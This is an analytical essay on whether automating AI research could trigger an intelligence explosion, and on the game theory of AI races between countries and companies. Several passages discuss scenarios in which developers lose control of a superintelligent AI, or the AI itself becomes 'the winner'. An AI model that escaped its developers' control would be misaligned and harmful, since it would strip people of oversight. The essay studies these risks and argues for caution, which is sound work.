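How much a lead is worth depends heavily on r. Suppose two companies have the same number of chips and follow the same path. The leader automates its research, and its first doubling takes a month. The follower does the same six months later, from the same starting point.

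| r | Leader's advantage when the follower starts | Leader's advantage a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 0.7 | 14-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 1 | 64-fold | 64-fold |
| 2 | The leader has already reached the limits of its software | None, if the follower has reached the same limits |

When r is below 1, the gap between the leader and the follower is large at first but mostly closes by itself. When r is 2, the leader finishes in less than four months, before the follower has begun.

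A value below 1 wouldn't make AI progress slow, though. Eth and Davidson calculate that at r = 0.7, if the first doubling takes one month, AI software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They think that is roughly the present yearly pace, which also depends on companies buying more and better chips.

### Estimates from human research

No AI has taken over all of AI research, so economists estimate r from research by people. They compare how fast software has improved in a field with how fast the research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson put most weight on Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, which is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. At 1.4, each doubling takes 18% less time than the last, while at 0.8 it takes 19% more. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain type of logic problem.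 Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) then repeated the exercise for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured effort by the number of published papers and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The 90% range for language models was entirely above 1, from about 1.1 to 3.2, but the other two ranges included values well below 1.

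Ho and Whitfill don't trust these numbers much. For example, counting papers about language misses the ideas that language researchers borrowed from image recognition. They tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022. Each year, the budget grew about 3.7-fold, the staff 2.3-fold, and software efficiency roughly threefold. Those figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. But this measure leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, and including it would raise r.

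The most prominent recent paper on the subject is Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They judge that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion. They also note that the estimates may be too high, because some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from greater computing power. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some famous ideas, such as the design behind today's language models, help a lot on big computers but rarely on small ones.

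These papers are not separate confirmations, because they all rely on the same small body of data. Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill, whose method also produced Epoch AI's earlier figures, and Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

All of these estimates assume that research effort grows in step with the number of AI researchers. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and in a software explosion the chips stay the same, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

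Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. If it is above 1, enough careful thinking can replace experiments. If it is below 1, a lack of experiments eventually stalls research, however many researchers there are. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity at 2.58, based on spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power got much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee, as companies do when one input can replace the other.

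They then assumed instead that an experiment is useful only if it is nearly as large as the biggest current models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

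So the same 27 data points lead to opposite conclusions. The pessimistic estimate is less reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit the result "could be badly wrong". The optimistic estimate uses better data but ignores the size of experiments.

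Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, in which more researchers always help but computing power accounts for two-thirds of the research effort. This divides r by three, which lowers their central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Progress would then slow down instead of accelerating.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let experiments use less computing power. This helps if small experiments are good enough, but not if experiments have to keep up with the largest models. The same algorithms make those models more powerful, so an experiment near their level takes as large a share of the chips as before. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, but nobody knows how far this goes. Ho and Whitfill suggest finding out by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. That seems a much better use of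 time than another regression on the same data, though only a few companies could afford to test ideas at full scale.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion have not adequately justified their belief that AI is likely to become many times more intelligent than the cleverest human within months or years. Rendall and colleagues rank the paper among the strongest criticisms available. According to Riley Harris's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad is doubtful because ideas get harder to find, a delay in any essential part of research can hold up the rest, and physical resources are limited. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

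Thorstad's main evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. Chips doubled in capacity about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took about 18 times as much research. Over that period, capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort per year doubled only about four times, so by this rough calculation r for chips was about 5. Diminishing returns can therefore be severe and still too weak to stop the feedback behind an explosion. The calculation overstates what researchers alone achieved, because the money also bought equipment, and a software explosion would add only researchers. The history of chips therefore supports the worry about experiments better than the worry about ideas.

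His point about hardware depends on how one measures intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold in 50 years, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as clever. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, linear gains. But chess ratings are logarithms, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. The same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds, and there is no fact about which scale is the right one for intelligence in general. (The people who estimate r mostly avoid the problem by measuring efficiency, but Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would arguably achieve little.)

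Thorstad is more convincing when he examines the opposing arguments. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2010 that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat cleverer than most people and could design a computer when they couldn't. Thorstad answers that this may hold at one level of intelligence but not at every higher level, and some of Turing's equally clever contemporaries designed no computers. Bostrom's version relied partly on the claim that computers had kept doubling in power with roughly constant effort, but the effort had grown enormously.

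That leaves the explosion unproven, which is all Thorstad claims. A commenter under Harris's summary objects that standard models of economic growth produce runaway growth despite strong diminishing returns, as long as AI can replace workers and the economy can keep making more of it. This is the same condition as r above 1, so the dispute depends on the value of r, which nobody has measured well.

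### How long each round takes

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that most models treat the feedback as continuous, like interest that compounds every instant. A company has to design a new AI, train it and put it to work before that AI can help with the next one. Chan and colleagues report that training alone can take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one full round the "generation time".

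In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs design faster computers and then run on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years. This result depends on each round of improvement being shorter than the last. Ord shows that if no round can take less than some minimum time, capability can't become infinite by any date, however much each round adds, though it can still grow faster than any exponential curve.

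An intelligence explosion could slow down well before AI reaches the limits of intelligence. Ord thinks a plausible course starts with growth at the pace of human researchers, speeds up as AI shortens each round of improvement, and then settles at a steady machine pace until it reaches those limits. If every round in the steady phase doubles capability, a six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable when a round takes six months, and 64 times as capable when it takes one month. The length of the shortest possible round may therefore matter as much to a race as r does, and Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long their rounds take.

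Even if AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated further, six months would bring as much progress as five years did before. Ord warns that AI that improves AI makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely, because it widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. But in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, he says that self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible.

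Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, are somewhat more inclined than Ord to expect an intelligence explosion. They put about a 60% chance on software progress alone compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% on it compressing more than ten. They describe these figures as guesses, and they disagree with Ord less than the tone of the public debate suggests.

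### What the companies report

By 2026, AI was doing a good deal of AI research. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic describes the latter as the share that its model Claude "leads", and noted in the September post that gave the 26% that its own models had made the ratings. Anthropic also decides what counts as leading, so outsiders can probably learn more from the speed of the rise than from the level.

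According to Chan and colleagues, the economist Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors judge in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026) that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. To be self-sustaining, AI would have to keep speeding up AI progress even if the companies stopped adding people and chips. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably getting close. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps growing at its recent rate, they project that by mid-2028 AI will handle research projects that take several months. But they also report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can finish, and that good test scores don't always make people more productive.

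Once AI can do a researcher's whole job, the AI workforce could be far larger than the human one. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

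They calculate that AI progress would then become ten times faster within about a year and a half, if nothing else got in the way. This looks too quick even on their own estimate of r, which averages about 1.4. Their formula implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. Ord, like Whitfill and Wu, assumes it would at most double the speed, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. With that limit and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in r, but it shows how much the exact figures in these forecasts depend on the choice of formula.

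### How fast will AI spread?

A company that built an AI far ahead of everyone else's would still have to put it to use, and people disagree about how long that would take. Two publications from April 2025 have come to represent the two sides.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow work of fitting those products into organisations. They note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. Hospitals, banks and courts have good reasons to adopt AI carefully, and people learn what a tool is good for mainly by using it.

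*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors, is a scenario in which a fictional American company automates its programming in early 2027 and has a superintelligence by the end of that year. The company uses its best AI for its own research before selling anything like it to the public. Because that research is the most important use of its AI, the company doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt the technology.

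The main disagreement is over whether AI can become extremely capable without long experience of the outside world. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it can. Kokotajlo and his co-authors could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about hospitals and still expect an intelligence explosion inside one company. The evidence so far fits both views, since AI writes most of Anthropic's code but the world economy is growing at about its usual rate.

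Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up other technology much, because someone still has to run experiments, find specialised materials and comply with regulations. If that is right, a company's AI could be years ahead of its rivals' without helping it make much better steel, medicines or missiles. Its advantage would be greatest in work done entirely on computers, especially hacking. The leader might then be very dangerous for a while but unable to dominate anyone for long, and its rivals would have time to copy what it built.

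### Which past technologies are fair comparisons?

Thorstad says that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. How extraordinary it is depends on which period of history one compares it with. It looks extraordinary compared with the steady growth of the last 150 years. But in a 1993 paper that Ord describes, the economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years growth sped up roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. If AI workers can have ideas too, a new acceleration would be a return to that pattern.

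Commenters on Harris's summary disagree about this. One says that accelerating growth has been normal for most of history. A defender of the paper replies that history contains a few jumps from one steady growth rate to a faster one, and that no economy has sustained faster-than-exponential growth. The records for most of those million years are too poor to settle the disagreement.

Electricity is a good comparison for how long factories and offices take to reorganise, but a poor one for AI's effect on research, because electricity can't do research. Computer chips are a closer comparison. Engineers use computers to design better chips, and that feedback has run for decades without causing runaway progress, but people have always done most of the remaining work. Chan and colleagues think AI differs because each improvement speeds up a growing share of the research. They estimate that once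 AI does all of it, the research workforce could grow 100-fold in months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

People who believe AI is a race usually compare it to the atomic bomb. The comparison fits only if AI also has a threshold, and present AI has none. If r is well above 1, fully automating research could become one, because a company that automated all of the work might leave a company that automated 95% of it far behind. People who choose the bomb or electricity as their model have usually already assumed something about r, perhaps without knowing it.

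### What each camp assumes

In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026) group experts by what they expect from AI. They work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and the AI company Conjecture, so they are not neutral, but their classification is useful.

| Doctrine | Progress once AI does AI research | Who controls the AI | Expected result |
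|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Extremely fast, with a growing gap between leader and followers | Its owner | The first owner can disarm everyone else |
| Extinction | Extremely fast | Nobody | Humanity dies out or permanently loses power |
| Replacement | Slower | People | AI does much of today's work, but separate states and markets survive |

The dominance camp's view relies on the most assumptions. Progress in research has to speed up further research so much that followers can't catch up, the resulting AI has to be able to defeat other countries' defences, and its owner has to keep control of it. A gap doesn't always grow once AI does the research, though Amadori and colleagues describe the camp as believing that it could only grow. When r is below 1, a follower on the same path closes most of the gap, as the example of the two companies shows.

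The extinction camp and the other camp that expects very fast progress disagree about control. Evidence for a high r therefore can't help anyone choose between them, although they recommend nearly opposite policies. The replacement camp's view depends on slower progress and on limits to what intelligence can achieve, so a sharp acceleration in research would seriously weaken it.

None of the three quite covers Davidson and Sytsma's scenario, in which AI replaces nearly all human labour, nothing grows explosively, and one country still slowly pulls ahead over a decade or two. Even if someone rejects the dominance doctrine because r is probably below 1, they could still be wrong to conclude that leads don't matter.

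### Why today's leads can't settle it

The short lags of 2026 occurred while people still set the pace of research, so they don't show that nobody can get far ahead in AI. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. Research would go at most 35% faster. If AI did 90% of the work, research would go up to ten times as fast, and at 99%, up to a hundred times as fast. Nearly all of the acceleration comes when AI does almost all of the work, so the lags could look ordinary until then.

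Ord has a more general reason for caution. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on returns over the whole course of development, and we can't determine those from measurements of one period because returns could later weaken or recover. He thinks measured returns still provide some evidence, though limited, and near the threshold for explosive growth the measurements are far too noisy to show which side we are on.

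Automated research could also make it harder for followers to keep up. America's advantage in computing power has given it only a short lead so far, partly because China also has plenty of talented researchers. If chips could do the work of researchers, the country with more chips would also have more research capacity. And a company whose AI was rapidly improving its own successor might prefer to use that AI internally rather than release it, which would leave rivals less to copy.

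Other changes would help the followers. If ideas still leaked out, the lead in time would tend to shrink as research sped up, as Kokotajlo came to see. A rival could also rent an AI able to automate research, or wait for a free one, instead of inventing its own. If free models stayed as close behind closed ones as they are now, the followers would start roughly half a year late, and at r = 0.5 they would have nearly caught up within about another year. With the same lag at r = 2, the leader would have finished before the followers started.

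## If AI is winner-takes-all, does it pay to race?

A government that was sure AI is winner-takes-all would still have to decide whether hurrying was worth the risk of an accident. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that if AI turns out like electricity or cars, a country that comes second can copy the leader and loses little by taking its time. He thinks winning matters only if AI improves itself so quickly that China could go from a six-month lead in the evening to fusion power and starships by morning. But if AI changed that much overnight, its makers would have no chance to find the faults in one version before the next replaced it. Everyone Alexander knows who expects progress that fast also expects it to end in disaster.

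He is answering people who don't worry about losing control of AI, because they see it as just another technology, but who also reject any delay, because they think America has to win. These views conflict, because if AI is just another technology, there is little to gain from winning.

Takeoff could also fall between harmless and uncontrollable. Suppose AI makes research ten times faster, but no faster than that. A six-month lead could then decide a conventional war. Yet each new model would still take weeks or months to train, and its makers could test it before building the next one. They might lose control of it, but that would no longer be close to certain. A lead could also matter without a sudden jump, as in Davidson's and Sytsma's scenarios, where one country pulls ahead over a decade or two.

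Alexander's dilemma fails in these middle cases, but they support racing less than they seem to. When a lead builds up over a decade, it comes mostly from growing faster than the rival each year, and a six-month head start matters much less. A government in that position would probably gain more from building power stations and chip factories than from skipping a few months of safety testing. Hurrying helps most in a fairly narrow range, where takeoff is fast enough for a few months to matter and slow enough for people to stay in control. AI may fall in that range, but anyone who calls for a race has to argue that it does.

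### Would it matter who won?

Alexander also doubts that the winner's identity would matter much, even if AI brought thousands of years of progress in a few years and people kept control of it. He expects there would be so much wealth that nobody would need to fight over how to divide it. He argues that Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and nobody could revolt against the owner of such an AI. The new ruler would only have to be "not actively a sadist", which Alexander thinks is true of Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg.

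Fear of revolt is only one reason for cruelty. Rulers have burned heretics who posed no threat to them, and a ruler who felt certain how people ought to live could impose that way of life without facing an election or an uprising. People can also harm the powerless without being sadistic, as most people who eat factory-farmed meat do without having anything against chickens. Another danger, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention, is that hasty developers could permanently fix poorly chosen values in place. In the middle cases there would be no such abundance, so a country that lost the race would still suffer for it.

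Alexander could rely on a weaker claim, that any two human winners differ less from each other than either does from extinction. Suppose a country values its own victory at 1 and extinction at 0, and racing raises its chance of winning from zero to one half. If it values its rival's victory at 0.8, racing raises the expected value of the outcome from 0.8 to 0.9, and an 11% chance of extinction cancels the gain. If it values its rival's victory at only 0.2, racing raises the expected value from 0.2 to 0.6, and the country should accept up to a 67% chance of extinction. So the case for racing depends heavily on how bad the rival's rule would be, and people who hate their rival will accept very high risks of extinction.

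### The winner may be the AI

In an ordinary arms race, one side wins. Katja Grace thinks the comparison with AI may fail here. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes three games to show why this matters. In the first, an arms race, building weapons costs one unit of wealth, and a side that builds while the other doesn't takes the other's ten units. In the second, a "suicide race", anyone who builds destroys everything both sides have. In the third, if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed, and otherwise the game works like the first.

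| One side's payoff | Neither builds | It builds alone | The other builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% risk of doom | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

Building is always the better choice in the arms race and never in the suicide race, where a rival's progress is therefore no reason to hurry. At a 50% risk, each side should do whatever the other does. With Grace's payoffs, the game changes at two levels of risk. A side should always build if the risk is below 45% and never if it is above 90%. She made the payoffs up, and the loss from real extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI, so the real thresholds could be much lower.

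Grace repeated the argument in a 2023 article for TIME, writing that "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but one man thinks that someone else might sprint, and that he could sprint more carefully himself.

In April 2026, she used another analogy on her blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, in which several cities hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates. Each fears that an enemy will get the treasure first, but nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. It isn't wise for a city to join in just because others are pulling hard. Hurrying doesn't make a contest a race, just as playing chess well doesn't win prizes at a tournament that only rewards draughts. Whether AI is a race matters because developers use the supposed race to justify endangering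 other people and to dismiss any attempt at an agreement.

One objection to the Trojan horse comparison is that a rival's horse might really contain treasure. If China built a superintelligence and kept control of it, the United States would have lost however prudently it had behaved. In Grace's 2022 essay, a friend makes this objection, arguing that the other side's values are probably worse and that even a small chance of surviving is worth fighting over when the whole future depends on who wins. Leaving its own horse outside also wouldn't keep Troy safe, because soldiers from the horse in the next city could march on it. A careful country therefore needs some way to influence its rival, and Grace spends much of her essay on how it might.

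### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far competing teams would cut their precautions if only the first AI counted. Their model gives each team a random level of skill between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its score is

score = skill − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If its safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

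Less safety gives a team a better chance of winning but makes its victory more dangerous. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the point at which no team can do better by changing its safety level alone, known as a Nash equilibrium. If the teams know nothing about anybody's skill, including their own, this is where

safety = μ / (e × number of teams)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It increases with μ, because teams gain less from skipping precautions when skill matters more.

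If every team knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team always wins, but its safety level is only its lead over the runner-up divided by e. For example, at e = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would have reason to cut its own precautions and overtake it.

For μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

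| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own skill | Teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster is more likely with five teams than with two in every column, and it is also more likely when teams know more about skill levels, but both patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own skill, only the less skilled ones take risks, and adding teams makes the winner less likely to be one of them. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, this lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five. When μ and e are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own.

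The model contains an argument for racing as well as one against it, because a leader with a large lead can be careful and still win. But a country has to build that lead first, and its rivals can see it trying. Today's developers are also close to the situation in the last column of the table, since public tests show roughly where each of them stands. Secrecy wouldn't be an easy remedy because, as Armstrong and colleagues admit, it makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

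The teams in this model can't negotiate, and one team's safety work doesn't help another. Grace's essay includes a spreadsheet model in which it can. In one of her examples, an AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into racing. A side that puts all its effort into safety is certain to lose, but the rival gets half the benefit of its safety work.

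Grace finds that this side should still go as slowly as possible. By a rough calculation, if both sides race, there is about a 14% chance of losing nearly everything, whoever wins. If one side works only on safety, this risk falls to about 7%. Grace also gives a 5% chance that the rival would waste a safe AI, which adds about 2.5%, for a total of 9.5%, still below 14%. The result depends on a racing rival using half of somebody else's safety work, which seems optimistic if the work would slow it down. Still, most people would have guessed that a doom risk of only 7% made racing the right choice.

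### From a prisoner's dilemma to a game of trust

People who think a race is inevitable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view, which they reject, with the following payoffs for one country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
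|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better in both columns, so both countries race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if neither had raced. This result depends only on the order of the numbers, not their exact values.

These payoffs don't include the risk of an accident that ruins both countries. Suppose such an accident is worth −10 to each country and has a 10% chance of happening if one races and a 20% chance if both do. These added numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

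| What the countries do | Calculation | Country's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | No risk | 3 |
| Country races alone | 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 | 2.6 |
| Country holds back, rival races | 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 10 | −1 |
| Both race | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 | −0.4 |

If the rival holds back, the country now does better to hold back too, since 3 is more than 2.6. If the rival races, the country still does better to race, since −0.4 is more than −1. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Both countries want mutual restraint, and neither would break it, but each will race if it expects the other to.

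Restraint is the better choice if a country thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to hold back. If that probability is q, restraint is worth 4q − 1 and racing is worth 3q − 0.4. The type of game depends on the risk from one country racing alone, assuming the other payoffs stay the same and the risk is still twice as high when both race. If that risk is below about 7%, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Between 7 and 14% it is a game of trust, and above 14% a country should hold back whatever its rival does.

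A 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, works out a more general threshold. Suppose that the winner takes from the loser exactly what it gains, that both sides are equally likely to win if they race, and that nothing changes if neither does. The game then becomes one of trust when

chance of doom > W / (W + D)

W is how good winning would be, and D is how bad doom would be. If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10%. The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more, so by their estimates an agreement may well be possible.

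The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be. If both sides hold back, nobody loses, so fear of losing gives neither a reason to break the agreement. But the worse losing would be, the surer each side has to be that the other will comply.

The formula depends on whose gains and losses it counts. A commenter on the post points out that an ageing executive might think superintelligence could save them from dying and let them live more or less forever, which makes W enormous. Grace makes a similar point in TIME about researchers and investors, who may care a great deal whether Meta beats Microsoft, though it hardly matters to anyone else. Countries could be in a game of trust while the people who run their AI companies still have good selfish reasons to race.

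Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma in a different way. They reduce the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would bring its own benefits. The last change is the most doubtful, since two countries can hold back without cooperating on anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain its rival will, because they think no country can be certain of that.

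### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner considers an arms control treaty for AI fanciful. In a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he argues that any government worried enough about AI to sign a treaty would also realise that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind forever. Each side would then be tempted to break the treaty by secretly starting an intelligence explosion, and would fear that the other was about to. He adds that climate treaties should be far easier, yet they haven't gone well.

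Hunter Ash, who says he is about as far from the AI safety movement as anyone can be, rejects the comparison between AGI and nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them only to deter an attack. He argues that building AGI is the same act as using it, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. By the post's formula, that is right only if doom would be no worse than winning would be good.

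Aschenbrenner's argument is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on the race being a prisoner's dilemma. In a game of trust, a country should still race if it can't be confident enough that its rival will hold back, and he argues that it never could be. He could be right about this even if both governments sincerely wanted a treaty.

Another reason to hurry, which Grace lists and Alexander had raised in an earlier post, is that a campaign to slow AI down would mostly affect the United States and the most careful companies, leaving the future to the reckless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss two more. Well-behaved AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so delay would postpone those benefits. Progress in safety may also depend on progress in AI, because researchers need powerful systems to study and could use them as assistants.

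On safety research, they reply that if racing makes AI develop twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation before the next arrives. Much safety research also consists of tests to determine when a developer should stop, but a developer in a race can't stop. Some dangers, such as misuse or a preventive war, would remain even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. Addressing them requires laws and agreements, which AI can't speed up much.

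Researchers at RAND are more pessimistic than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum about the game itself. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon study the choice facing the United States and China. Their main finding, as given in RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025), is that a prisoner's dilemma could develop in which each country pushes ahead as fast as possible because it is afraid to slow down. Whether it does depends on how large the shared danger is compared with the advantage of winning.

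*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts from a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, yet both countries sabotage each other.

Players who meet repeatedly can do better, because each can punish the other for defecting. With the original payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 2, a country that breaks an agreement gains 1 now and then loses 1 in every later round when both race. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if there is at least an even chance of another round each time. Companies that release a new model every few months may be in a game like this. But a race that ends in permanent domination has a last round, when an agreement is most likely to fail.

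Governments have options besides racing and slowing down. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make itself less vulnerable, regardless of who reaches AGI first or how fast. Their plan includes ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. If the plan worked, coming second would be less frightening, which would weaken the case for racing.

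### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this is a reason not to race. They warn that rivals might attack a project to build superintelligence, citing a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war.

The assumption also implies that losing control of AI would be more dangerous. An AI that can defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's as well, so losing control of it even once could be disastrous. Losing control would also be more likely, because only very rapid progress would put one country so far ahead, and such progress would leave less time to develop new methods of control.

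Supporters of an American project want it to save democracy from dictatorship, but it could destroy democracy even if the AI stayed under control. Whoever ran the project, whether a company, an official or a security agency, would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as over foreign rivals, and could stage a coup. Katzke and Futerman add that a fast, secret project would give the public no say in how to prevent this. The risk of a coup seriously weakens the moral case for racing, though it may do less to discourage the people who expect to be in charge.

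Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries are in a trust dilemma, but they give an example in which racing looks reasonable. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If a Chinese superintelligence is as bad as a loss of control, a US government that cares only about its own survival should build it, unless an agreement brings the chance of Chinese development below 10%. The calculation leaves out the war that the American project might provoke.

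The answer then depends on whether each country can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that they can, because they expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. That was a reasonable guess in 2024, but it looks less likely now. Companies train their most advanced models in the same kinds of data centres that serve their customers, and those models increasingly help to build their successors, so inspectors might be able to count the chips in a building but not tell what they were used for.

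### When talk creates the race

Talk can decide the outcome of a game of trust, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it makes little difference because both sides will race whatever they say. With the illustrative payoffs above, a country that is 70% sure its rival will hold back should hold back too. If a few speeches about winning reduce its confidence to 50%, it should race, even though the technology and the rival's real intentions haven't changed. The rival then sees it racing and races too.

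Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A country that races may convince its rival that racing is the only way to avoid domination, or that mutual restraint is impossible. They are more confident that racing changes the rival's beliefs than that it changes its real interests. But false beliefs are enough to start a race. The Manhattan Project's scientists raced against a German programme that barely existed.

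Countries also show more restraint than people who call a race inevitable suggest. Grace lists valuable technologies that many countries have slowed down or given up because of safety or ethics, mostly without a treaty, including human cloning and the genetic modification of people. When a scientist in China edited the genes of human babies, China imprisoned him, although the technology might have made the country more competitive. None of these technologies offered a chance at world domination, so restraint is harder with AI. But her examples are evidence against the idea that countries always build whatever would give them an advantage.

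### The calls to slow down together

In January 2026, according to Semafor, Amodei wrote that democracies must move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. On 12 September, he put much more weight on caution in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.

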